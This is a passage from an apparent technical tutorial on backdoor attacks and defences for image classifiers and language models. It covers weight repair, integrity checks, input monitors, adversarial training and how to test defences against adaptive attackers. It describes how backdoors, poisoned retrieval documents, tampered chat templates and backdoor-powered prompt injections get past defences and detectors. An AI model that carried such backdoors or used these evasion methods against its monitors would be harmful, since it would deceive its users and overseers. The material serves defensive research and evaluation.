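Other training methods target poisoned data instead. Anti-backdoor learning picks out likely poisoned examples early in training and then makes the model unlearn them, so it inspects the data during training rather than before.

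### Repairing a finished model

A defender who has only the finished model can inspect and change its weights. Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images to that class. The defender can then use the recovered pattern to repair the model, by adding it to clean images of every class and fine-tuning the model on them until the pattern no longer pushes it toward any one class.

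This repair works well if the recovered pattern is close to the real trigger. In Weng and colleagues' tests on ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 models, it cut the success rate of a sticker trigger from 100% to 0.1%. It cut the success rate of a complicated watermark trigger only from 99.7% to 39.3%, because Neural Cleanse is poor at recovering complex triggers.

Methods for repairing a backdoored language model differ mainly in what the defender has to know. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights without the training data or a clean copy of the model, but the defender must already know the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) doesn't require knowing the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor and then removes it, hoping that the unknown backdoor uses the same internal mechanism and disappears with it.

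Some evidence supports that hope. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) trained models with eight backdoors, such as ones that switched the output to French or capital letters, then removed one at a time. Removing one backdoor could also suppress others. But the same researchers planted all eight, each triggered by three random words, so an attacker's backdoor might have less in common with the defender's.

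### Checking weights and shipped files

An integrity check shows whether a file has changed, without any judgement about whether its contents are safe. It usually works like this:

1. The publisher computes a cryptographic hash of every file in the release. A hash is a short code that almost certainly changes if even one bit of the file does.
2. The publisher signs the list of hashes with a private key, so that nobody else can issue a false list in the publisher's name.
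3. The user recomputes the hashes before loading the files and compares them with the list.
4. On a running system, the operator repeats the comparison on the copy of the weights in memory.

Wu and colleagues describe checks of the last kind as a defence against attacks on the weights of a deployed model.

An integrity check can detect a setup only if t_set comes after the signing. A backdoor learned in training is already in the file when the publisher signs it, so the file will pass every integrity check. The same applies to a code repository tampered with before release.

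To detect bit flips, the check also has to cover the copy of the model in memory, not the file on disk. It will reveal a tampered chat template only if the hash covers the template and the user compares that hash with the original developer's list. If the user relies on a list of hashes from the volunteer who re-uploaded the model, the tampered file will match.

### Monitoring inputs and outputs

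A customer who can't see the weights can still test each input before trusting the answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, designed a monitor called TeCo that needs only the model's labels:

1. Record the model's label for the image.
2. Apply a common kind of damage, such as noise, at severity 1, then 2, and so on up to 5, and note the first severity at which the label changes. If it never changes, write down 6.
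3. Repeat this for 15 kinds of damage.
4. Compute the standard deviation of the 15 numbers, and flag the image if it exceeds a threshold.

On clean images, a backdoored model tends to fail at similar severities whatever kind of damage is applied. A trigger may survive some kinds completely but fail immediately under others. With four kinds of damage, for example, a clean image might give 3, 3, 4 and 3 (standard deviation 0.4), and a triggered one 1, 6, 6 and 2 (standard deviation 2.3).

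TeCo can need up to 75 extra queries per image, which may be too slow for a car. STRIP is faster, but it needs confidence scores and a supply of clean images, because it lays clean images over the suspicious one and measures how much the model's answers vary. NEO, which covers parts of the image, is also faster and needs only labels, but it assumes that the trigger is a small patch.

Text is harder to monitor. A filter that looks for rare or misspelled words can catch the earliest kind of text trigger, but it is much less useful when the trigger is an ordinary sentence. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) notes that newer attacks use words that suit the context, a sentence structure or a writing style, all of which are harder to detect.

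Limits on what a model can do don't depend on recognising the trigger. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that slow a model down or make it use more computation, sometimes without changing its answer. A monitor that checks only whether answers are correct may miss these attacks. A cap on computation limits the damage whether the attack came through a poisoned dataset, a prompt or a flipped bit, but it has to apply before the computationally heavy step. If an attacker floods an object detector with false candidate objects, limiting how many objects it reports won't save the time it has already spent comparing the candidates.

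The same reasoning applies to agents. If a person must approve every downloaded script, the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted through web text can't run the attacker's script by itself, although the person might still approve it.

### Which defences can act on which attacks

In the table below, "can act" means that the defence examines or changes the right thing at the right time to stop the attack, though it may not succeed. "Cannot act" means that the defence wouldn't stop the attack even if it worked exactly as designed. Robust training includes later fine-tuning for robustness.

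| Attack | Filtering training data | Robust training | Inspecting the weights | Checksums on weights and files | Input monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Can act | Depends: the training must suit the trigger | Can act | Depends: someone must have signed the data before the poisoning | Depends: the trigger must look unusual |
| Weights edited before release | Cannot act | Depends: it must come after the edit | Can act | Depends: someone must have signed the file before the edit | Depends: the trigger must look unusual |
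| Bit flips in memory | Cannot act | Depends: it must prepare the model for changed weights | Depends: someone must inspect the copy in memory | Depends: the check must read memory, not the disk | Depends: the trigger must look unusual |
| Tampered chat template | Cannot act | Depends: it must cover planted instructions | Cannot act | Depends: the developer's own list must cover the template | Depends: the monitor must see what the template adds |
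| Planted document in a retrieval store | Cannot act | Depends: it must cover planted instructions | Cannot act | Depends: the documents must have an approved version | Depends: the monitor must see the retrieved text |
| Film on the lens, with trigger word | Cannot act | Depends: it must cover changes as large as the film's | Cannot act | Cannot act | Depends: the monitor must recognise a pattern that is in every image |
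| One slightly altered image | Cannot act | Can act | Cannot act | Cannot act | Depends: the monitor must look for perturbations as well as triggers |

Input monitoring is the only defence besides robust training with no "cannot act" in its column, because each of these attacks needs an input to set it off. But every entry in that column has a condition, so a defender who relies on monitoring alone is assuming they know what the trigger looks like.

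Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act also treats these attacks separately, listing data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples individually among the threats that high-risk AI systems must address where appropriate. According to the amended text on EUR-Lex, this requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

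### How adversarial training can make backdoors worse

A defence against one family of attacks can make a model more vulnerable to another. Weng and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training images with a small sticker in the corner, leaving the labels correct. They trained one model normally and one adversarially, using ℓ∞ perturbations for the latter with ε = 0.3 on a 0–1 scale for MNIST and 8/255 for the other two datasets. The table shows how often the trigger worked.

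| Dataset | Trigger size | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 × 3 pixels | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 × 3 pixels | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 21 × 21 pixels | 3.9% | 65.4% |

With less poisoned data, the gap grew on CIFAR-10 but shrank on the other two datasets. At a poison rate of 1%, adversarial training raised the attack's success rate from 15.2% to 88.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.6% to 20.8% on ImageNet. The success rate of a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 rose from 31.1% to 69.8%, and the rates also rose for watermarks and for a trigger that removed the blue from part of the image.

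Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features the models learn. Ordinary models rely partly on faint patterns that people can't see. Adversarial training makes those patterns useless, so the model relies on sturdier ones, such as a sticker that always appears with the same label. The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* judged this explanation a better way to present the result than a general trade-off, because the evidence concerns triggers that agree with the labels.

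One of Weng and colleagues' own results doesn't fit a trade-off between adversarial and backdoor robustness. On CIFAR-10, adding layers meant to remove noise, without adversarial training, raised the trigger's success rate from 64.1% to 99.6%. Accuracy under adversarial attack stayed at 0%, so the model became easier to backdoor without becoming more robust to adversarial examples.

### When adversarial training helps

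Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023) suspected that earlier studies had tried too few settings. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, they tested six backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 and varied the size and type of perturbation. Besides ℓ∞ training, they used spatial training, which moves pixels instead of changing their colours.

For a 3 × 3 checkerboard with correct labels and a poison rate of 0.5%, they found, as Weng and colleagues had, that the trigger's success rose with ε, and it was still 100% at 12/255. At 16/255 it fell almost to zero, but clean accuracy was then only about 70%. Spatial training with a small budget also brought success close to zero, probably because moving the pixels scrambles a small patch, and it kept clean accuracy at about 85%.

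The results were reversed for triggers spread over the whole image. When the attacker blended a faint picture into each poisoned image, ℓ∞ training with a budget of only 4/255 nearly eliminated the backdoor, while spatial training failed even at the largest budget. For a faint wave pattern, ℓ∞ training needed a budget of 12/255.

The two studies therefore agree where they overlap. Weng and colleagues' main experiments used ℓ∞ training, and their CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 is too small to help against a checkerboard. Their watermark result is harder to reconcile with the other study, because ℓ∞ training at 8/255 raised the attack's success rate from 84.2% to 90.9%, although the wave pattern shows that some whole-image triggers need a larger ε than others. It is also unclear why the checkerboard fails at 16/255, since a change of that size is far too small to erase a high-contrast patch.

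Adversarial training may work better against backdoors that use wrong labels. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports that a backdoor worked every time after ordinary training but at most 5% of the time after adversarial training with PGD. With 5% of the data poisoned, the adversarially trained model got 7% of the training labels wrong, compared with 2% without poison, which is about the increase one would expect if it ignored the poisoned labels. If a trigger is within the perturbation limit, a robust model must give the same answer with and without it, so it can't fit both the true label and the attacker's. This conflict doesn't arise when the poisoned examples are correctly labelled.

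A defender rarely knows the trigger, so Gao and colleagues' composite training combines spatial and ℓ∞ perturbations. For each batch, it moves the pixels, then adds an ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 4/255, with random noise mixed into both to preserve accuracy, and updates the weights. On CIFAR-10, this brought almost all of the six attacks below 10% success; the wave pattern was the exception. Composite training reduced but did not eliminate the checkerboard backdoor at poison rates of 5% and 10%.

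Adversarial training may also make later repair easier. After the Neural Cleanse repair, the complicated watermark still worked 39.3% of the time on Weng and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 model but only 1.2% on their adversarially trained one. The labels also differed in this comparison, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

Adversarial training gives less consistent protection against found triggers. Tao and colleagues searched five adversarially trained ImageNet models for natural backdoors. One search found small patterns that worked more than 70% of the time on models trained against small perturbations, and it failed only on the model trained against the largest perturbations. Triggers from another search worked 20% of the time on a model trained with an ℓ2 limit of 1.0, but 60% of the time on one trained with a limit of 3.0.

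### Adversarial training in language models

Developers often use red teaming for adversarial training of language models. They search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to answer them properly. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* reports that this only hides a backdoor. A red team is unlikely to find the trigger, so the model can learn to behave well on the prompts found by the red team and still respond to the trigger.

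*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) avoids this problem by perturbing the model's internal activations instead of its prompts. The researchers trained the model to prefer harmless answers despite these perturbations, so they didn't need to find the trigger, though they did need to know roughly what the harmful answers looked like. This method was far more successful at removing the backdoors, with no clear loss of performance on ordinary prompts.

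That condition matters in practice. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) examined BEEAR, a similar defence that perturbs embeddings (the vectors that represent words) and trains the model to refuse harmful requests. This training suits a backdoor that makes the model comply with such requests. If the backdoor instead makes the model refuse ordinary requests, the defence may encourage the same behaviour as the attack. BEEAR's success against this kind of backdoor varied greatly between models.

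Other recent results are more favourable. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), the defender poisoned 1% of the instruction-training data with their own triggers, which cut the attacker's success rate to near zero across several trigger types. *Patronus* (2025) used adversarial training on a text-embedding model, which reduced the success rate of some attacks from 100% to the level of a clean model. These studies test whether training can remove or block a backdoor. They don't settle whether a robust language model learns a new backdoor more easily, as Weng and colleagues found for image classifiers.

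A single defence can sometimes work against attacks set up at different stages. *Critical-CoT* (2026) fine-tuned language models to recognise reasoning steps that an attacker had inserted. This reduced the success rate of backdoors planted through examples in the prompt from over 80% to below 1%, with triggers that were not used in the fine-tuning. It also worked against backdoors that attackers had fine-tuned into the weights. The defence could cover both attacks because both corrupt the model's visible reasoning. It would therefore probably not help against a backdoor that changes only the final answer.

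Attackers can also combine stages. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) reports an attack that poisoned 2% of a model's fine-tuning data so that a later prompt injection containing the trigger would get past defences that stop ordinary injections. Testing those defences only on a clean model would not reveal this weakness.

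## Testing a defence fairly

The two studies of adversarial training against backdoors seemed to disagree until one compared the perturbation sizes they had used. Many results on defences depend on choices of that sort, and the people who make them have usually designed the defence as well. A fair test puts those choices in the open and gives the attack a real chance of working. It runs roughly in this order:

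1. State what the attacker and the defender can each see, change and query.
2. Choose attacks that the defence claims to stop, and check that each one works on an undefended model.
3. Run some attacks outside the claim too, but report them separately.
4. Give every defence in the comparison the same clean data, computing time and tuning.
5. Let the attacker redesign the attack with full knowledge of the defence.
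6. Run controls on a clean model, on inputs without the trigger, and with the defence applied to a model that nobody attacked.
7. Repeat the whole experiment and report the spread.

### What published tests leave out

In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, with 67% doing so at the security conferences and 55% at the AI ones. That count doesn't fit the introduction's remark that such tests almost never happen.

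Over 73% of the papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, the easiest of the common image datasets, and only about 20% used the harder ImageNet-1K. The paper's conclusion gives 73% as the share that used *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10, which is a much stronger claim. Nearly 60% of the defences act after training, and 33% act during it. Only about 5% of the papers give a running time.

Abad and colleagues then ran about 3,000 experiments, combining five attacks, four poison rates, four model architectures and three datasets. They tested 15 or 16 defences (the paper gives both numbers). The table shows average results for five of these defences at a poison rate of 0.5%.

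| Defence | When it acts | CIFAR-100: ASR | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: ASR | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBD | After training | 0.0% | 3.5% | Did not finish | Did not finish |
| Metasift | Before training | 8.3% | 12.6% | 0.1% | 71.0% |
| NAD | After training | 32.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 0.1% |
| PDB | During training | 34.3% | 64.6% | Did not finish | Did not finish |
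| BadExpert | After training | 66.8% | 81.0% | 58.4% | 76.8% |

On CIFAR-100, AIBD has the best possible attack success rate (ASR) because the model can hardly recognise anything. Its clean accuracy is 3.5%, compared with 1% for guessing among the 100 classes and an average of about 80% for the same architectures with no attack and no defence. AIBD rather than the poison caused this loss, since clean accuracy was only 3.6% when AIBD was used without an attack.

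NAD failed in the opposite way on ImageNet. Its clean accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing, and its ASR was 50.0% even with no poison in the data. Most likely, the ruined models gave every image the same label, which in about half the runs happened to be the attacker's target. ASR can therefore be low without any protection or high without any backdoor, and only the accompanying clean accuracy shows when this has happened.

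Metasift was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet, but it left the model almost unusable on CIFAR-100. Testing it on either dataset alone would be misleading.

These experiments cover only images. Abad and colleagues ran every defence at its default settings. They considered this the only fair option, but admit that it probably understates how well several of the defences work. AIBD's 3.5% may reflect settings that don't suit CIFAR-100 rather than a flaw in the method. They also didn't hold the defences to a single threat model, so some had resources that others lacked. The results are good evidence that a defence's published figures may not hold in a new setting, but much weaker evidence about which defence is best.

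### Stating both sides' access

*SCR* (2026), which introduces a filter for poisoned training images, states its threat model clearly. The attacker contributes some of the images and can change their labels if the attack requires it, but controls neither the model nor the training. The defender sees the whole dataset and controls training, but doesn't know whether any images are poisoned, how many, in what way, or which label the attacker wants. The defender also has a small set of labelled images known to be clean.

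That clean set is easy to overlook. The city that bought a traffic-sign classifier from a vanished supplier may have no clean images, and would have to photograph and label some before using a defence that needs them. The eight-line threat-model form covers the attacker well, but a defence test also needs lines for the defender's clean data, computing time and spare models.

In a fair test, the attacker should normally know how the defence works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) takes this rule from cryptography, where designers assume that the method is public and only a key is secret. The paper allows a defence to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system.

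*Probe before You Talk* (2025) presents a detector for backdoored language models that relies on a probe, a harmful request that a safe model refuses. Detection failed when the poisoner knew the exact probe and trained the backdoor around it. The paper calls that setting unrealistic because the defender can hide the probe and keep changing it. This is reasonable, since a probe is easy to replace, but the detector should next be tested against a poisoner who knows what kind of probe to expect and trains the backdoor around hundreds of such probes.

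### Attacks inside and outside the claim

If designers claim that their defence resists changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.5, an attack that exceeds that norm hasn't broken the defence, even if it stays within a small ℓ∞ limit. Carlini and colleagues still consider such a result worth publishing, because it shows the defence may be of limited use in practice. The designers should report it too, under its own heading.

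Success against one family of attacks says little about another, as Wu and colleagues note of adversarial training and backdoors.

Among the attacks a defence is meant to resist, testing a variety matters more than testing a large number. PGD and a close variant will mostly fool the same images, so using both adds little. A different kind of attack may fool other images. Suppose one attack fools 40 of 100 images and another fools a different 40. Accuracy is 60% under each, but an attacker who can try both will succeed on 80 images, so the accuracy to report is 20%. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as safe only if it survives every attack.

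Each attack also has to work when there is no defence. In Abad and colleagues' undefended ImageNet models, one attack succeeded at most 0.07% of the time and another at most 1.72%, so any defence would look perfect against them. WaNet, which plants its trigger by slightly warping the image, succeeded only 34% to 48% of the time on undefended CIFAR-100 models, so a defence that leaves it at 40% may have had no effect.

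Quick checks can show whether an adversarial-example attack is working properly. A many-step attack should beat a single-step one, and a larger ε should never make the attack less successful. With a large enough ε, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. If a query-only attack does better than a gradient-based one, the defence is probably hiding the gradients without removing the weakness.

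### Giving compared defences the same resources

A repair method with 5,000 clean images will usually beat one with 500, regardless of which method is better. A useful baseline is to only fine-tune the suspect model on the same clean images, because if a more complicated defence can't beat that, its added complexity isn't helping.

Computing time matters for a similar reason. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* points out that fine-tuning will remove a backdoor if it goes on long enough, because it then amounts to training the model again. The researchers therefore stopped fine-tuning after five passes through the data. They also stopped pruning, which deletes parts of the network, once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 5%. Limits like these make it possible to compare what defences achieve for the same computing time and loss of accuracy.

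Tuning is harder to equalise, because designers know their own method best. Abad and colleagues suggest either using default settings for every defence or putting the same effort into tuning each one. Tuning should use different attacks from those in the final test, because a real defender doesn't know which trigger an attacker will use. Settings chosen to defeat a sticker in the corner of an image may be useless against other triggers.

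### How an attacker adapts

Researchers on adversarial examples learned to distrust easy tests earlier than backdoor researchers did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They also got past all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, although almost all of the designers had tried adaptive attacks.

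Designers often mistakenly reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that worked were simpler than those the designers had tried, but no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate the process of adapting an attack to a defence. By that standard, the 58% in Abad and colleagues' survey is an upper limit on the share of backdoor defences that have had a proper adaptive test.

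The problem persists in language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and prompt injections.

How an attacker can adapt depends on whether the attacker or the defender has to commit first. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) examines tools that people use to add faint perturbations to their own photographs before posting them online. The users hope that any face-recognition model trained on those photographs will later fail to recognise their faces. Here the "attacker" is the person in the picture, and the "defender" is the company collecting pictures.

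Once the company has copied a photograph, the person can't change the perturbation. The company can train against the tool, which is public, or wait for better models. Fawkes, one such tool, came out in July 2020 and had 500,000 downloads by April 2021, but it was already ineffective against a face-recognition model released that March. With adversarial examples the order is reversed, because the defender has to deploy first and the attacker can then study what was deployed.

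A fair adaptive test of a defence against poisoned data therefore goes like this:

1. The attacker gets the defence's code and practises on models of their own.
2. The attacker designs new poison to get past the defence, and then can't change it.
3. The defender trains a model on the poisoned data and applies the defence from the beginning.
4. The attacker tries the trigger on the result.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) follows these rules. Its defence relies on models learning poisoned examples faster than clean ones, so the adaptive attacker used a stand-in model to design poison that a model would learn slowly. On CIFAR-10, the defence cut the new poison's success rate from 99.99% to 0%, while clean accuracy rose from 88.23% to 94.49%. Readers also need to know whether the model did learn the new poison more slowly, because otherwise the attack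 didn't challenge the assumption behind the defence.

A fair test of a defence with several parts needs an attack on each part. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) examines training examples with both the suspect model and CLIP, a separate model that links images to text. The adaptive attackers in its tests knew the whole method but could only add poisoned training examples. They used stealthier triggers to get past the first check, and examples that mixed features of different classes to get past the second.

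An attacker who acts through inputs can optimise against the complete system, including any detector in front of the model. *DEFUSE* (2026) reports such a test. Its detector reconstructs each image from the model's internal representation and becomes suspicious if the result doesn't resemble the original. The attacker used 20 steps of PGD to make triggered images reconstruct well. This cut the detector's AUROC to 0.78. (AUROC is the probability that the detector finds a random bad image more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

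Adding random noise to the perturbed images brought the score back up to 0.90. The attacker had prepared for a detector without noise, so this recovery may not hold against an attacker who expects it. The next round should let the attacker account for the noise by averaging the gradient over many random draws, a standard technique. The same defence can also need testing against poisoning. *DEFUSE* covers a poisoner whose images end up in the data used to build the detector, and reports little effect.

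| Attack | When the attacker must commit | What the attacker does in a fair adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Before training | Designs new poison for the defence and leaves it fixed while the defender trains |
| Edited weights | Before release | Edits a fresh copy with the defence in mind, then hands it over |
| Adversarial example | When the input arrives | Optimises every input against the whole defended system |
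| AnyDoor with a film on the lens | When the film goes on | Optimises the pattern against the defended system, then leaves it fixed for all later questions |
| Document in a retrieval store | When the system stores it | Rewrites the text to pass the filters, then leaves it fixed while users ask questions |

Once the film is on the lens, the camera's operator can switch to a new defence and so move second.

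### What an attack success rate includes

A perfect defence can appear to fail if the attack success rate (ASR) includes inputs that already belong to the attacker's class, as it does in the *BadTemplate* tests. Suppose a test set has 100 images in each of ten classes and the attacker's label is "truck". The tester adds the trigger to all 1,000 images and counts how many the model labels "truck". Even if the defence has removed the backdoor completely, the model still labels the 100 real trucks correctly, so the ASR is about 10%.

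*BITE* (2022) avoids this by leaving such items out of the count. If a paper has included them and the ten classes are equal in size, a reader can correct the figure:

ASR on the other classes = (reported ASR − 0.1) / 0.9

A reported 28% then becomes 20%. This assumes that the model labels nearly all the real trucks correctly.

Some triggers also work on models that nobody has tampered with. Suppose a trigger succeeds on 90% of inputs to a backdoored model and on 12% of the same inputs to a clean one. The backdoor accounts for only 78 of the 90 percentage points. A perfect repair would lower the attack success rate (ASR) to about 12% rather than zero, so a defence that lowers it to 14% has removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect.

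Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, proposed reporting this difference for text classifiers:

ASRD = |ASR on the poisoned model − ASR on the clean model|

How much of the attack success rate (ASR) came from poisoning depended on the type of trigger. With a simple inserted trigger, the ASR on film reviews was 8.9% for a clean model and 100% for a poisoned one. With a particular sentence structure as the trigger, it was 25.5% for the clean model and 98.2% for the poisoned one. When the trigger was a writing style, clean models gave the attacker's label more than 80% of the time in most tests. In one test on hate speech, rewriting the text as poetry worked on 88.6% of inputs to the clean model and 90.0% to the poisoned one, so poisoning added only 1.4 percentage points.

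Shen and colleagues found two reasons why attacks that rewrite text can also succeed on a clean model. Rewriting produced odd sentences unlike anything in the training data, and it sometimes changed the meaning so much that the attacker's label was correct. A small flaw in their formula, the ASRD, is that it takes the absolute difference between the success rates on the poisoned and clean models. The result would still be positive if a trigger worked better on the clean model, so it's safer to report both rates.

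Papers on image models need the same control. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* reports how often each attack works on both the clean and the backdoored model. On one network, the trigger for getting ships classified as trucks worked 33% of the time on the clean model and 93% on the backdoored one, which is evidence for a backdoor. On another network, the trigger for getting cars classified as trucks worked 91% of the time on the clean model and 95% on the backdoored one, with overlapping margins of error, so it is mostly an ordinary adversarial attack.

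Testing a defence on trigger-free prompts, like those of Hu and colleagues, also shows whether it reacts to the trigger or to something else in the input. Applying it to an unpoisoned model shows how much it degrades the model for a user who was never attacked, who may well be the typical user. Abad and colleagues found that most papers don't discuss this effect. In their own runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-100 models, a defence called I-BAU left clean accuracy at 39.6%.

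### One attempt or many

An ASR usually gives the chance that a single attempt works. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − s)^N

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability s = 8%, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.92³², or about 93%. A defence that blocks 92% of attempts therefore gives little protection against an attacker who needs only one success and loses nothing by failing.

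The formula depends on the attempts being independent. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, applied the same reasoning to defences that add fresh random noise each time they process an image. An attacker who keeps submitting the same image will eventually get noise that lets the attack succeed. A deterministic system gives the same answer to the same image every time, so the attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it, but can still try a different one.

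Removing the randomness can also make a defence less accurate under attack. Lucas and colleagues tested one defence that adds noise to an image and then cleans it up. Its accuracy under a standard attack was 88% with new noise each time and 67% with the same noise every time. Alternating between two noise patterns raised it to 83%. The safer version depends on how many tries the attacker gets, so a test of a randomised defence should report results for one attempt and for many.

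Applying the formula to an average can also exaggerate the danger. Hu and colleagues' rare-string trigger worked in 1.8% of single attempts. At that rate, 32 independent attempts would succeed at least once 44% of the time, but the measured figure was 10.5%. The successes were concentrated on certain prompts, and other prompts failed however often the researchers tried them. Measuring the many-attempt rate directly for each prompt is better than calculating it from the average.

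### Reporting the spread across runs

Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, using a simple patch trigger at a poison rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy varied little between runs for most defences, but the attack success rate (ASR) varied widely for more than half. A single run could have made many of those defences look much better or worse than they usually are.

For a poisoning attack, each run should include choosing the examples to poison, training the model and applying the defence. Testing the same model on more images gives a more precise figure for that model but doesn't show how much the result would vary if another were trained. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* used ten random seeds and found that one trigger worked on clean models 53% of the time, plus or minus 30 percentage points. Training only one clean model could therefore have given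 a figure far from 53%.

A result of zero needs a margin of error too. If a trigger fails on all 200 test images, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.5% (at the 95% confidence level). At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 32 independent attempts is 38%.

### Auditing a claim line by line

TriggerWash is an invented defence meant to repair a finished image classifier. Each row of the table covers one part of its designers' claim.

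| Line of the claim | What is unfair or missing | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "TriggerWash protects image classifiers against backdoor and adversarial attacks." | The main tests cover only poisoned data. | Claim protection against poisoned data, and state that the defender has the finished model and 2,500 clean images. |
| "We tested it on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poison rate, with a corner sticker and a faint pattern over the whole image." | One easy dataset, and far more poison than many attackers could manage. | Add a larger dataset, a second architecture, lower poison rates and clean-label poison. |
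| "Across all 10,000 test images, the sticker's success fell from 97% to 10%." | The count includes 1,000 images that really belong to the attacker's class. | Leave them out. The figures become about 97% and 0%. |
| "The faint pattern's success on the other nine classes fell from 90% to 14%, so part of the backdoor remains." | There is no clean-model control. | Test a clean model. If the pattern works on 12% of its inputs, only 2 points remain to explain. |
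| "The best rival left the sticker at 31%." | The rival had 500 clean images and default settings. TriggerWash had 2,500 and a week of tuning. | Give both the same images, time and tuning, and add plain fine-tuning as a baseline. |
| "Clean accuracy was 94%." | The designers measured it before the repair. | Measure it afterwards, and also after repairing a model that nobody poisoned. |
| "Attackers who know the defence fail too, since PGD on the triggered images did not bring the backdoor back." | This attacker changes inputs, but the claim is about poisoned data. | Let a poisoner design new poison for TriggerWash, then train and repair from the beginning. Report the PGD result separately. |
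| "We left out adversarial patches, as TriggerWash had no effect on them." | The first line promises protection against adversarial attacks. | Narrow the claim, then report the patches as an attack outside it. |
| "In a chatbot version, only 8% of triggered requests succeed." | This is a single-attempt rate, and for a different kind of model. | Report it separately, with a measured rate for 32 attempts. It would be about 93% if the attempts were independent. |
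| "All figures are from our best run." | The best run says little about the next one. | Give the mean and range of at least five complete runs. |

If a clean model turns out to give the attacker's label on 12% of inputs with the faint pattern, the designers could publish a narrower claim without running more experiments: "In our best run on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training data poisoned and 2,500 clean images for the repair, TriggerWash cut the sticker's success rate from about 97% to about 0%. It cut the faint pattern's success rate from 90% to 14%, compared with 12% on a clean model. We have not yet measured clean accuracy after the repair, compared TriggerWash with its rival on equal terms, or tested it against a poisoner who knows how it works."
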